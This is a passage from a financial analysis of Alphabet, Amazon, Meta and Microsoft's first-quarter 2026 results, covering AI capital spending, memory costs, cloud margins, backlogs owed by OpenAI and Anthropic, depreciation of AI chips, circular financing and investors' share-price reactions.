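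Alphabet and Amazon did not attribute any change in their plans to component prices, but they had to buy memory too. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked Alphabet whether its guidance allowed for inflation among its suppliers, and Pichai said it did. Apart from the $5 billion for Intersect, Alphabet's range had not changed since February, so either the company had expected the higher prices then, or it would now get less computing for the same money. The same may be true of Amazon, which kept its figure at $200 billion. Amazon's release listed the supply of memory chips among the risks to its forecasts.

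If Microsoft depreciates its $25 billion of higher component costs over six years, its profit will fall by about $4 billion a year without the company gaining any extra servers. Cloud companies may be able to pass some of this cost on to customers while capacity is short. But if memory later becomes cheaper, competitors that buy then will have lower costs.

Memory prices also hurt Microsoft as a seller of PC software. Hood expected revenue from Windows licences sold to computer makers to fall by nearly a fifth in the next quarter. She attributed about six percentage points of the fall to a smaller market, as memory made computers more expensive, and another six to manufacturers using stock they had built up as memory prices rose.

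### Spending for the rest of 2026

In the first quarter the four companies spent $130.6 billion, well under 25% of what they planned for the year. The next table shows the average each would have to spend per quarter from April to December to meet its guidance.

| Company | First quarter ($bn) | Average for each remaining quarter ($bn) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 35.7 | 48–51 | 35–44% |
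| Amazon | 43.2 | 52 | 21% |
| Meta | 19.8 | 35–42 | 77–110% |
| Microsoft | 31.9 | 53 | 65% |
| Total | 130.6 | 188–198 | 44–52% |

Microsoft's increase would come mostly after June. If it spent a little over $40 billion from April to June, it would have nearly $120 billion left for the second half of the year, or about $59 billion a quarter. Karl Keirstead of UBS arrived at a similar figure during the call and asked whether Microsoft could obtain that much equipment. Hood said she felt "quite good" about it, because much of the money was for processors and storage, which Microsoft can install faster than it can put up buildings.

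Shortages could still delay deliveries into 2027, in which case the companies would spend less than $725 billion in 2026 without having cut their plans. Further price rises would raise spending, which could then reach the forecast even if fewer servers arrived. Meta's forecast range is $20 billion wide, which leaves room for either outcome.

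## How much AI profit the results showed

None of the companies that reported on 29 and 30 April publishes the profit it makes from AI. They gave growth rates for some AI products, the value of signed contracts, and the profits of cloud divisions that also sell much older services. Several of the week's most impressive figures depended on the prospects of one customer, Anthropic.

### AI revenue

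The annualised revenue of Microsoft's AI business had passed $37 billion, up 123% from a year earlier. That is about $9 billion a quarter, or 11% of the company's revenue. Quarterly AI revenue rose by about $5 billion over the year, which was 40% of Microsoft's total revenue growth.

Microsoft did not split the $37 billion between its own AI products and the computing it rents to developers such as OpenAI. At list price, 20 million Copilot subscriptions would bring in $7.2 billion a year, so most of the total presumably came from Azure. Some of that probably came from OpenAI, which was paying its bills partly with cash from investors.

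Alphabet gave a growth rate without an amount. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai said that revenue from products built on its generative AI models had grown nearly 800%, or almost ninefold. Revenue can grow that fast from a very small base, but Google Cloud's total revenue increase of $7.7 billion sets an upper limit. If these AI products supplied the whole increase, their revenue rose from just under $1 billion a quarter to about $8.7 billion. If they supplied half, it reached about $4.3 billion. The lower figure is more realistic, because revenue from rented AI chips, ordinary cloud services and office software also grew strongly. The 800% figure appears to exclude those rented chips, consumer subscriptions to Gemini and any extra advertising revenue that AI brings to Search.

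For Amazon, the closest equivalent is the $15 billion of annualised AI revenue at AWS that Zawya cited before the results. That is about a tenth of AWS's sales and excludes whatever AI contributes to Amazon's shops, warehouses and advertising. Adding up the three companies' figures makes little sense because each company decides for itself what counts as AI.

All three figures are sales, before the cost of chips, electricity and research. Microsoft's accounts allow a rough estimate of the profit on its AI sales. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of a service, including depreciation on its servers, but before research and marketing. Microsoft's cloud gross margin fell from 69% in early 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, to 66% a year later. Over that year, quarterly cloud revenue rose by $12.1 billion and gross profit by about $6.7 billion.

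If the $7 billion of growth outside AI earned a 70% margin, close to the old average, it would have contributed $4.9 billion of gross profit. That would leave $1.8 billion on the additional $5.1 billion of AI revenue, a margin of about 35%. Microsoft rounds its margins, so the AI margin could be anywhere from 25% to 45%. The estimate also assumes that all the AI revenue belongs to the cloud business and that margins on existing sales did not change. If it is roughly right, AI sales covered their direct costs but earned about half as much gross profit per dollar of revenue as the rest of the cloud business.

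Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, asked Amy Hood why margins were rising if AI was supposed to be so expensive. Hood replied that margins in Microsoft's AI business had been better than those of its cloud business at the same stage, though she gave no figure. She also said that Microsoft pays nothing for the technology it gets from its partners, which helps its margins. The company's overall operating margin rose slightly, to 46%, because operating expenses grew only 9%, half as fast as revenue. The cloud's gross margin was falling, however, and Hood expected it to be about 64% in the next quarter.

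### What the cloud divisions earned

Operating income at the cloud divisions is the closest published figure to an AI profit. Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment includes older server software as well as Azure.

| Division | Operating income, Q1 2025 ($bn) | Operating income, Q1 2026 ($bn) | Margin, Q1 2025 | Margin, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 2.2 | 6.6 | 18% | 33% |
| AWS | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39% | 38% |
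| Microsoft Intelligent Cloud | 11.1 | 13.8 | 41% | 40% |

Google Cloud's profit tripled while Alphabet was adding servers as fast as it could, which is the best evidence in the April results that AI spending can be profitable. But Google Cloud's 33% margin somewhat overstates its profitability. Alphabet's two main divisions, Google Services and Google Cloud, earned $47.2 billion between them, while the whole company earned $39.7 billion. The $7.5 billion difference went to ventures such as the robotaxi company Waymo and to central costs, which include research on Alphabet's general AI models. If Alphabet charged $2 billion of that research to Google Cloud, the division's margin would fall to 23%.

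Together the three divisions earned almost $10 billion more than a year earlier, or about $39 billion at an annual rate. JPMorgan's February figures imply that their parent companies spent roughly $340 billion on capex in 2025. At that annual rate, the additional pre-tax profit equalled about 11% of a year's capex.

That ratio overstates the return on AI spending to the extent that ordinary cloud services produced some of the extra profit. Counting the full $340 billion lowers the ratio, however, because part of that money paid for warehouses, search and data centres that had not opened. Much of the depreciation had yet to reach the accounts, although a steady 11% after depreciation would be a respectable return. Microsoft's payments for property and equipment rose 84% from a year earlier, while its depreciation and similar charges rose only 31%.

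### Who owes the backlog

Backlogs of signed contracts grew much faster than profits. In February, *AI Boom* (Evans, 2026) put the combined backlog of Microsoft, Oracle, AWS and Google Cloud at $1.63 trillion. By the end of March, Google Cloud's backlog had nearly doubled and AWS's had grown by half.

| Company | End of 2025 ($bn) | End of March 2026 ($bn) | Share due from OpenAI and Anthropic in March |
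|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 625 | 627 | About 45%, from OpenAI |
| Google Cloud | 240 | 462 | About 43%, from Anthropic |
| AWS | 244 | 364 | Not published; probably at least a third |

Microsoft had disclosed in January that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog. It gave no new percentage in April, but a minimum can be calculated from its accounts. The total backlog had been $315 billion a year earlier, and the portion from customers other than OpenAI had since grown 26%. Even if none of the $315 billion came from OpenAI, that portion could have reached only $397 billion, which leaves at least $230 billion, or 37% of the new total, for OpenAI. New bookings from the other customers rose 7%. Those customers were therefore signing contracts at a normal pace, and the total had doubled because of OpenAI's commitments.

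Most of the increase in Google Cloud's backlog, which at first looked like broad new demand, may have come from a single contract with Anthropic. The two companies had announced the contract without a price, but on 5 May The Information's *Anthropic Commits to Spending $200 Billion on Google’s Cloud and Chips* (2026) reported its size. It runs for five years from 2027 and equals more than 40% of the backlog, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. If all of it entered the backlog in the first quarter, it accounted for $200 billion of the $222 billion increase, and the rest of the backlog grew by only 9%.

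The timing leaves some doubt about that. The Standard's *Anthropic commits to spending US$200 billion on Google’s cloud and chips* dated the agreement to April, so Alphabet may have counted only part of it in the quarter that ended on 31 March. Alphabet attributed the increase to demand for its business AI products and to sales of its TPU chips, which it included in the backlog for the first time. It said most of the total came from typical cloud contracts.

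Andy Jassy told analysts that AWS's $364 billion backlog had "reasonable breadth" and was "not just one customer or two customers," MarketBeat reported. The backlog did not yet include a new Anthropic contract worth more than $100 billion. Parekh, in *AI*, quoted The Information's estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for over half of the $2 trillion in backlogs at the major cloud providers. If the two labs' share is taken as $1 trillion, subtracting about $280 billion at Microsoft, $200 billion at Google and $300 billion at Oracle leaves about $220 billion at AWS. If that includes the new Anthropic contract, the two labs made up about a third of AWS's published backlog, and if not, about 60%. Jassy's description could be accurate in either case, because AWS could have many other customers and still depend heavily on these two.

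The value of these contracts depends on how much the two labs can pay. Their combined annualised revenue was about $55 billion in April, and they had promised the cloud companies roughly 18 times that. Anthropic's contract with Google alone averages $40 billion a year, while its annualised revenue was about $30 billion. Anthropic's revenue had been growing fast enough to pass $40 billion well before 2027, but the company also has to pay Amazon, its staff and its other suppliers.

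If either of these two very large customers, both AI labs, failed to raise a funding round, hundreds of billions of dollars could disappear from several backlogs, and the other lab would probably find it harder to raise money too. A backlog spread over thousands of businesses would fall gradually if some of them cut back.

Demand outside the two labs was still considerable. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the leading AI developers, including the labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Alphabet reported that customers were exceeding their initial commitments by 45% and that it had signed twice as many contracts worth $100 million to $1 billion as a year earlier. The backlogs therefore overstate how much the cloud companies' current business depends on OpenAI and Anthropic. They are a better guide to 2027 and later, when the largest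 contracts begin. Epoch AI also thought the top labs might take a much larger share of computing power within a few years.

### Earnings without the one-off items

Alphabet earned $5.11 a share, while analysts had expected $2.63, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud revenue growth hits 63% in Q1 to $20 billion*. Almost all of the difference came from a $36.9 billion gain on its stakes in other companies. When a private company sells new shares at a higher price, an existing shareholder can revalue its stake and record the increase as profit without selling shares or receiving cash. Constellation Research said it was unclear how much of Alphabet's gain came from Anthropic.

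Amazon did name the company, reporting that its net income of $30.3 billion included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investment in Anthropic. A headline in The Next Web called the quarter "half-built" on this gain, which is a slight exaggeration because it compares a pre-tax gain with after-tax profit. After tax at the federal rate of 21%, the gain was worth about $13.3 billion, or 44% of the quarter's profit.

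Meta's one-off item was a tax benefit of about $8 billion, unrelated to AI, that added roughly $3.10 to its earnings per share. The next table removes the one-off items, applying the 21% tax rate to the investment gains. Amazon's consensus figure comes from Kaohoon International's *Amazon Posts Robust 1Q26 Earnings from AWS Growth and Surging AI Investment* (2026), and Meta's comes from FactSet.

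| Company | Reported earnings per share | Consensus | Reported difference | Without one-off items | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $5.11 | $2.63 | +94% | about $2.73 | +4% |
| Amazon | $2.78 | $1.62 | +72% | about $1.56 | −4% |
| Meta | $10.44 | $6.67 | +57% | about $7.30 | +9% |

The restated figures are approximate, since the companies' actual tax on the gains may differ. At a rate of 25%, Amazon's earnings per share without the gain would be $1.62, exactly the consensus. But Amazon's operating income, which excludes the Anthropic gain, was $23.9 billion against an expected $20.9 billion, so its business did better than this comparison suggests. Alphabet's revenue beat the consensus by nearly 3%, about the same margin as its restated earnings. All three companies had a good quarter, though not nearly as good as their reported earnings per share implied.

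Microsoft's profit needed almost no adjustment for its investment in OpenAI, which reduced net income by only $14 million and left earnings per share unchanged at $4.27.

The gains on Anthropic are a return on shares, and they do not show whether a data centre earns back its cost. An investor could still count them as AI profit, because Alphabet and Amazon took a risk on an AI company early and their stakes are now worth far more. Amazon (2026) reported that its gains grew to $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter, mainly from Anthropic. Such stakes can also lose value. In the third quarter, Alphabet's operating income rose 30% while its net income fell, mainly because of an unrealised loss on its stake in SpaceX, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026).

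The Anthropic gains and part of the backlog both depend on Anthropic's sales growth. Investors value Anthropic highly because they expect its sales to keep growing, and it needs those sales to pay Google and Amazon. If the growth stopped, Alphabet and Amazon would have to write down their stakes and would probably lose part of their backlogs at about the same time.

### Cash and borrowing

Free cash flow is a stricter measure than profit because it excludes gains from revaluing a stake, which provide no cash to pay for servers. Alphabet's operations brought in $45.8 billion during the quarter, and it spent $35.7 billion of that on capex, leaving $10.1 billion. That was well below the average quarterly pace of the previous twelve months, when free cash flow totaled $64.4 billion. Alphabet had $126.8 billion in cash and securities, more than enough to repay its $77.5 billion of long-term debt.

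Microsoft's free cash flow fell to $15.8 billion from $20.3 billion a year earlier, even though its cash from operations grew 26%. It had about $40 billion of debt, slightly less than in June 2025, but it also uses leases to finance data centres. Neither its free cash flow nor its reported debt includes the $4.7 billion of finance leases that began in the quarter. The balance-sheet line that includes most of its long-term finance leases grew from $45.2 billion to $61.5 billion in nine months.

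Amazon's free cash flow fell to $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March, from $25.9 billion a year earlier. Cash from operations rose by about $35 billion, but purchases of property and equipment rose by $59.3 billion. Asked about this, Jassy said he had "high confidence" that AWS's 2026 capex would earn good returns, and that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of it. Those customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, so his answer depends on how reliable the backlog is.

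Free cash flow was falling at Microsoft and Amazon even before the much higher spending planned for the rest of 2026. If Alphabet's capex rose by half and its operations brought in no more cash, its quarterly free cash flow would fall from $10.1 billion to minus $7.8 billion. Alphabet could cover that from its savings for years, but most companies that build or rent out data centres have no such savings. AI accounted for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*).

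Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, had described this change in January. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected AI companies to move from paying with operating cash to borrowing, increasingly from private lenders. They judged the risks to the financial system moderate but thought the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations.

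### How long the chips will last

All the profit figures above depend on how quickly companies depreciate their servers. Alphabet spreads the cost over six years and Meta over five and a half. Critics such as Nigel Green thought AI hardware stayed useful for only two to three years.

Microsoft plans to spend $190 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of that goes on processors and other short-lived equipment, as in the first quarter, the equipment will cost about $127 billion. Depreciation would be $21 billion a year if Microsoft spread that cost over six years, and $42 billion a year if it used three. The difference equals about 14% of Microsoft's annual operating income at the April rate. If the company bought the same amount three years running, the gap would reach about $63 billion a year.

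The best-known version of the criticism came from Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008. In November 2025 he estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His main evidence was that Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. The companies' own announcements support him on this. Alphabet said in April that its new TPU for running models performed 80% better per dollar than the previous generation. Once customers can get as many of the new chips as they want, the owner of an old one has to cut its rental price by about 44% to offer the same performance per dollar.

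Amazon has partly accepted the argument. At the start of 2025 it shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its estimate the same month, even though the two companies were buying similar equipment. The accounting rules therefore give managers a lot of discretion over how long they assume servers will last.

Nvidia answered Burry in a memo to analysts. It said that customers depreciated its chips over four to six years because they used them that long, and that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still heavily used and profitable. Nvidia benefits if buyers expect its chips to last, but other evidence supported its claim. Google Cloud was still renting out Nvidia's Hopper chips, a design from 2022, alongside newer ones. Better software also gets more work from hardware a company already owns. Microsoft said it had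 raised the output of its most-used Copilot models by 40% by improving both software and hardware.

The evidence from old chips is weaker than it looks, however, because it comes from a shortage. Customers who cannot get new chips will pay well for old ones, but they may stop when the data centres now under construction open. Burry's evidence also has a weakness, because a better chip does not make an old one worthless. The owner has already paid for the old chip and will keep running it as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

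The two sides are partly talking about different things. A chip can run for six years and still earn most of its money in the first three. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, earns $12,000 after running costs in its first year, and earns a third less each year after that.

| Year | Earnings after running costs ($) | Depreciation over six years ($) | Reported profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
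| 2 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 5,300 | 5,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 3,600 | 5,000 | −1,400 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 5,000 | −2,600 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 5,000 | −3,400 |

The owner earns about $2,900 over the chip's life, so buying it was sensible, and the six-year estimate is correct. But the accounts show more than $10,000 of profit in the first three years and more than $7,000 of losses after that. A company that buys more chips every year can hide the later losses for a long time, since most of its chips are new. The hyperscalers' servers were unusually new in April 2026, so if AI chips lose value in this way, that quarter's profits were too high even if Nvidia is right about how long its chips run.

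### Circular financing

The BIS returned to the subject in stronger terms in June, when its *Annual Economic Report 2026* described circular financing as the most prominent part of a "complex web of private arrangements" in the AI industry. In these deals, chipmakers and hyperscalers buy shares in AI labs or smaller cloud companies, which then commit to buying chips or computing power for several years.

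BIS economists also tried to measure how much of the industry's business came from circular deals. They used company filings and press reports to collect the multi-year commitments that companies had announced by April 2026, then sorted both the labs' spending and the revenue that hyperscalers and chipmakers expected into circular and ordinary deals. They concluded that circular deals, together with data centres that outside builders lease to hyperscalers, made up "a sizeable share" of the industry's financing and future revenue, but the report's text gives no percentage.

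Counting circular contracts by the BIS's definition exaggerates how much money returns to the investor. Alphabet agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which in turn committed $200 billion to Google Cloud, so the deal counts as circular. But even if Anthropic received the full $40 billion and spent it all on Google Cloud, that would cover only a fifth of the contract. The other $160 billion would have to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

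The BIS worried about the size of these deals and how little companies disclose about their terms. It also saw a risk that borrowers would pledge the same asset to more than one lender. The leases often contain exit clauses that protect a hyperscaler that wants to leave, but the builder still has its debts. Construction and engineering firms have comparatively weak finances, so the BIS thought they would be especially exposed if the hyperscalers cut spending.

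Its explanation for the overspending is that if companies believe only a few of them will dominate AI, each has a reason to outspend the others. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion and spend $40 billion each. Together they come out $20 billion ahead. If each raises its spending to $60 billion, the market is still worth $100 billion and together they lose $20 billion. In the BIS's model, the industry's total return likewise falls as competition drives up capital spending, and it can turn negative if AI proves half as productive as expected and some of the financing unwinds. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and Lichtenberg noted that the BIS stopped short of calling the boom a bubble.

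These deals can reasonably be seen as ordinary supplier finance. Carmakers lend to their customers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier often understands a customer's business better than a bank does, and a car sale is still real when the manufacturer arranges the loan. Anthropic had real customers, and its annualised revenue more than tripled in about four months. If it failed while computing was scarce, Google and Amazon could rent the same capacity to somebody else.

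Alphabet and Amazon have less protection against losses than a carmaker that lends to its customers. A carmaker's finance arm has a repayment schedule, a claim on the car and many thousands of borrowers. Alphabet and Amazon hold shares in Anthropic, whose shareholders would be paid last if it went bankrupt, and they also expect it to be one of their largest customers. Telecoms equipment makers financed their customers in a similar way in the late 1990s. When many of those customers failed, the manufacturers lost both the loans and the future orders.

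Whether Anthropic's contract proves sound depends mainly on who pays the $160 billion that Alphabet's investment cannot cover. If businesses that use Claude pay it, Alphabet will simply have helped a good customer grow. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 made that more likely than it had been a year earlier, but the payments to Google would not begin until 2027.

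## How investors responded to the results

On 30 April, the day after the hyperscalers reported, Alphabet's market value rose by about $420 billion and Meta's fell by about $145 billion. Both companies had beaten sales forecasts and raised their spending plans. Most commentators attributed the difference to Google's cloud sales, but at least one other explanation fits the share prices equally well.

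### What the shares did

Reports from the first evening are hard to reconcile. Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*, reported that after hours Alphabet rose almost 7%, Meta fell more than 6% and Microsoft was flat. Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026) reported that Amazon rose about 4% and put Meta's fall between 4% and 7%. According to AltIndex's *Winners and Losers From Tech's Biggest Earnings Day of 2026* (2026), Amazon's shares jumped, then dropped as much as 7%, then recovered. After-hours prices swing easily because few shares are traded, and executives were still answering analysts' questions for part of the evening.

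In premarket trading the next morning, Amazon was up 3% and Microsoft 1%, according to Mint's *Alphabet jumps, Meta tumbles* (2026). Minutes after the market opened, Amazon was down 2% and Microsoft 3.7%, according to CNA's *Meta shares plummet near 10% after earnings, Google skyrockets*. Amazon recovered and closed higher, but many of the articles that listed it among the day's losers were published before the close.

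The 30 April closing prices below come from Briefing.com's market report, *Stocks end April at record highs on strong earnings growth* (2026). Apple reported a day after the other companies, so its figures are for the evening of 30 April and the close on 1 May.

| Company | After hours | Next close | Change in market value ($bn) | Move implied by options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | +6% to +7% | +9.97% | about +420 | 4.8% |
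| Amazon | +3% to +4% | +0.77% | about +20 | 6.2% |
| Meta | −4% to −7% | −8.55% | about −145 | 6.4% |
| Microsoft | roughly flat | −3.93% | about −125 | 6.2% |
| Apple | +1.9% | +3.24% | about +130 | 1.2% (see below) |

The changes in market value are estimates. For the hyperscalers, each is the change in share price multiplied by the number of shares, which is calculated from the company's profit and earnings per share. The estimates are consistent with *Big tech earnings show split between AI trade winners and losers* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times that put the gap between Alphabet's gain and Meta's loss at $566 billion. The four companies together gained about $170 billion.

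*Options Brief* (Hoorelbeke, 2026), written for the trading platform Saxo on the day of the results, gave the share price moves that option prices implied for the hyperscalers. Alphabet's shares moved twice as far as implied, and Meta's about a third further than implied. Microsoft's fall was well within the implied range, and Amazon's rise was tiny by comparison. *Buckling Up for a Potentially Big Afternoon* (Sosnick, 2026) gave somewhat larger implied moves, from 5.6% for Alphabet to 7.5% for Amazon and Meta, but the overall pattern is the same. It also listed how each company's shares had moved after its last six earnings reports. Alphabet's had moved by an average of only 2.65%, so a 10% rise was very unusual.

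Apple's shares rose 0.4% on 30 April before its results came out. That evening they ranged from a loss of 1.2% to a gain of 5.4%, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple stock sees slight bump following Q2 2026 earnings report* (2026). The next day's rise was their biggest in months. Apple had forecast revenue growth of up to 17% for the current quarter, far more than analysts expected. *Earnings Volatility Watch* (Cingari, 2026) gave an implied move of 1.16% for Apple, but its method clearly differs from Saxo's, since it gave only 2.4% for Meta. Scaling Apple's figure up by the ratio between the two Meta figures gives about 3%, close to the actual move.

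### Did investors reward cloud sales?

Wealth Professional's *What happened on Big Tech earnings night?* concluded that markets reward heavy AI spending only when it shows up in cloud revenue. Tech Brew's *Big tech’s AI spending problem is getting bigger* (2026) likewise argued that only Google's revenue gains, and its claim that it could not meet demand, had persuaded investors not to sell. Shares in Meta, which has no cloud customers, fell furthest.

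Cloud revenue relative to analysts' forecasts explains the share price changes better than cloud growth does. Google Cloud's revenue was 11% above consensus, AWS's was 2.6% above, and that of Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment was 1.2% above. The companies' share price changes followed the same order, with Meta last. Azure grew faster than AWS, at 40% compared with 28%, but Microsoft's shares fell and Amazon's rose.

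| Company | Share price, 30 April | Cloud revenue against consensus | Total revenue against consensus | Capex plan against earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | +10.0% | +11% | +2.7% | +2.8% |
| Amazon | +0.8% | +2.6% | +2.4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | −3.9% | +1.2% | +1.8% | +23% |
| Meta | −8.6% | no cloud business | +1.5% | +8% |

Brent Thill of Jefferies and Dan Nathan of RiskReversal Advisors told CNBC that Google was taking market share from other cloud providers. That might help explain why investors were unenthusiastic about Microsoft and Amazon. But Google Cloud, Azure and AWS were all growing faster than before.

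Strong cloud sales did not support Alphabet's share price for long. In July its shares fell more than 7% in a day after it reported that cloud revenue had grown 82% (Nordqvist, 2026, *Alphabet and Tesla AI spending worries shake tech stocks*).

### The size of the spending increases

Investors may have punished the companies that raised their capital spending plans most. The midpoint of Alphabet's range rose from $180 billion to $185 billion, or 2.8%, and Meta's from $125 billion to $135 billion, or 8%. Amazon kept its figure at $200 billion. Microsoft had given no earlier figure, but its forecast of $190 billion was 23% higher than the $154.6 billion analysts had expected.

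This separates the two companies whose shares rose from the two whose shares fell, but it ranks the companies within each pair in the wrong order. Alphabet's shares did far better than Amazon's, even though Amazon did not raise its plan. Microsoft's shares fell less than half as far as Meta's, even though Microsoft's surprise was almost three times as large in percentage terms.

The losses were also much larger than the extra spending. Even if Meta's extra $10 billion earned nothing, shareholders would directly lose $10 billion, and they lost more than 14 times that. Microsoft's shareholders lost about $125 billion after a capex surprise of $35 billion. Capex can explain such losses only if it changed investors' broader expectations, for example by leading them to expect further increases in later years or to doubt the return on the whole programme. Meta gave them reason for both, since Susan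 Li said the company kept underestimating its needs, and Mark Zuckerberg had no precise plan for earning the money back.

Capital spending during the quarter does not explain the share price moves. Meta spent $19.8 billion when analysts expected about $27.6 billion, and Microsoft spent $31.9 billion against an expected $34.9 billion. Amazon spent more than analysts expected, and its shares rose. If investors were reacting to capital spending, they were reacting to the companies' plans rather than to what they had spent so far.

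The timing of Microsoft's fall is also odd. Amy Hood gave the $190 billion forecast on the evening of 29 April, but the shares were slightly up before trading opened the next morning. Large investors may have waited for normal trading before selling, or needed the night to work out what the forecast meant for later profits.

### Sales forecasts and profits

Total revenue matches the share price moves as closely as cloud revenue does. Compared with the consensus figures in Cingari's preview, Alphabet had the largest surprise, followed by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which is also how their shares ranked. The differences are very small, however. If analysts had expected $55.3 billion from Meta instead of $55.5 billion, it would have tied with Microsoft.

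Guidance may have mattered more. Meta forecast revenue of $58 billion to $61 billion for the next quarter, about what analysts expected. South's *3 of 4 Mag 7 Tech Giants Slumped on CapEx Concerns* reports that Nathan Peterson of the brokerage Charles Schwab thought "inline guidance" from Meta and Amazon was not enough when their capital budgets kept growing. His explanation fails for Amazon, whose shares ended the day higher, but it is convincing for Meta. In January, Meta announced a much bigger increase in capex together with a surprisingly strong sales forecast, and its shares rose 10%. In April, the increase was smaller and the sales forecast ordinary, and its shares fell almost 9%. Meta had no cloud business either time, so the lack of one does not explain the different reactions. Apple's shares also rose after a strong forecast, which fits Peterson's explanation.

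Earnings per share explain much less of the share-price moves, although they were the most striking numbers of the evening. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. stocks rally to the finish of their best month since 2020* (2026) linked Alphabet's jump to a profit almost double what analysts had expected. But Meta's shares fell the most, even though its reported earnings per share beat consensus by 57%. Excluding one-off items makes the match between earnings and share prices worse, because Meta then beat consensus by the most among the three companies that reported such items.

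### Cash and borrowing

Bob Savage, a strategist at the bank BNY, told Bloomberg that investors were punishing companies that borrowed to build data centres and rewarding those that had the cash to build them and earned good money from them. Meta was reportedly selling up to $25 billion of bonds that week, while Alphabet had far more cash and securities than long-term debt.

Savage's explanation doesn't fit Amazon or Microsoft well. Amazon's shares rose even though its free cash flow had almost disappeared. Microsoft had more free cash flow in the quarter than Alphabet, but its shares fell. Alphabet had itself sold more than $20 billion of bonds in February. The explanation might still account for part of the fall in Meta's shares, especially if shareholders disliked learning of higher spending and new debt in the same week.

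### Too few companies to tell

Four companies can finish in 24 different orders, so a measure unrelated to share prices has a 1 in 24 chance of matching their order. If commentators look at ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one matches is about 35%. Surprises in cloud revenue and total revenue both matched on 30 April, but the two measures overlap because cloud revenue is part of the total.

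AltIndex, which sells data to private investors, calculates an "AI score" from signals such as hiring, web traffic and app downloads. The score also ranked Alphabet first, followed by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. AltIndex took this as support for its score and suggested that investors were punishing firms that cut jobs while raising capital spending. However, its article gave Meta's score as both 52 and 56, and the higher figure would put Meta above Microsoft.

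Alphabet and Meta also differed in several ways, any of which could have produced the gap in investors' reactions. Alphabet had a cloud business, a large revenue surprise, a small capex increase and plenty of cash, while Meta had no cloud business, a small revenue surprise, a larger capex increase and a bond sale. To separate the effects of these differences, an analyst would need cases such as a company with excellent cloud sales and a huge increase in capex.

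Adding Sosnick's six earlier reactions for each company gives 28 cases. The earlier quarters add some evidence, but the total is less informative than 28 independent cases would be, because many fell on the same evenings, when the companies shared the same market mood, and investors' concerns changed from one quarter to the next. Meta's last three reactions before April were a rise of 10.4%, a fall of 11.3% and a rise of 11.3%.

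### The Federal Reserve, oil and Iran

The US Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate at 3.5% to 3.75% on 29 April, as investors had expected. The 8-to-4 vote was its most divided since 1992, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher, S&P 500, Nasdaq notch biggest monthly gains* (2026). Oil also rose after the White House confirmed that President Donald Trump had told officials to prepare for a long blockade of Iranian ports. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 4/29/2026* (2026) reported that Brent crude, the international benchmark, gained nearly 6% and that traders gave up almost all hope of a rate cut in 2026. The S&P 500 still ended the day almost unchanged.

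Most of this happened before the companies reported. The Federal Reserve published its decision at 2 p.m., two hours before the market closed, and the share moves of 30 April are measured from that close. They therefore exclude most of the market's reaction to the vote.

Oil prices swung again overnight. With talks between the United States and Iran stalled, the most actively traded Brent contract reached $114.70 a barrel before settling at $110.40, nearly where it had been the day before. The yield on ten-year government bonds eased from 4.42% to 4.38%. New figures showed that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.0% in the first quarter, and new unemployment claims were the lowest since 1969. The S&P 500 rose 1.0% to a record 7,209 and finished its best month since 2020.

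Calmer oil and bond markets probably helped most shares a little. They can't explain the gap of more than 18 percentage points between Alphabet's and Meta's share-price moves, but they matter more for Amazon's 0.8% gain. Based on the companies' index weights from 10 April, Alphabet added nearly 0.6 percentage points to the S&P 500 that day, while Meta and Microsoft together subtracted almost 0.4. Shares outside the four companies rose by about 0.9% on average, so Amazon's gain was ordinary for the day and its results had hardly any visible effect on its price.

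The war may also have hurt Meta directly. The number of people using its apps each day fell for the first time since it began publishing the figure, by about 20 million out of more than 3.5 billion, or about 0.6%. Meta attributed the decline to internet disruptions in Iran and restrictions on WhatsApp in Russia. In *Meta, Microsoft Stock Stalled by Capex Obstacles*, Martin (2026) named a weak outlook for user growth, alongside capex, as a reason Meta's shares fell. Such a small decline would do little harm if it came only from Iran and Russia, but investors might have worried that it was the start of a trend.

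### The shares that fell on 28 April

Oracle's shares jumped almost 7% on 1 May, according to Trading Economics' *Nasdaq 100 and S&P 500 Notch Records* (2026). This more than made up for the 4.1% they lost on 28 April, after the report on OpenAI's missed targets. The jump came two days after the hyperscalers' results, and Iran submitted a new proposal to the United States on 1 May, so the results may not have been the only cause.

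Bond investors had been calmer from the start. LongPort's *OpenAI's 'Ghost Story' Hits Stocks Hard, but Bond Market Remains Unfazed* reported that the yield on Oracle bonds due in 2036 rose by only about 0.09 percentage points on 28 April, much less than it rose in December after Oracle raised its capex forecast. The 0.09-point rise would add about $9 million a year to Oracle's interest payments on $10 billion of new debt.

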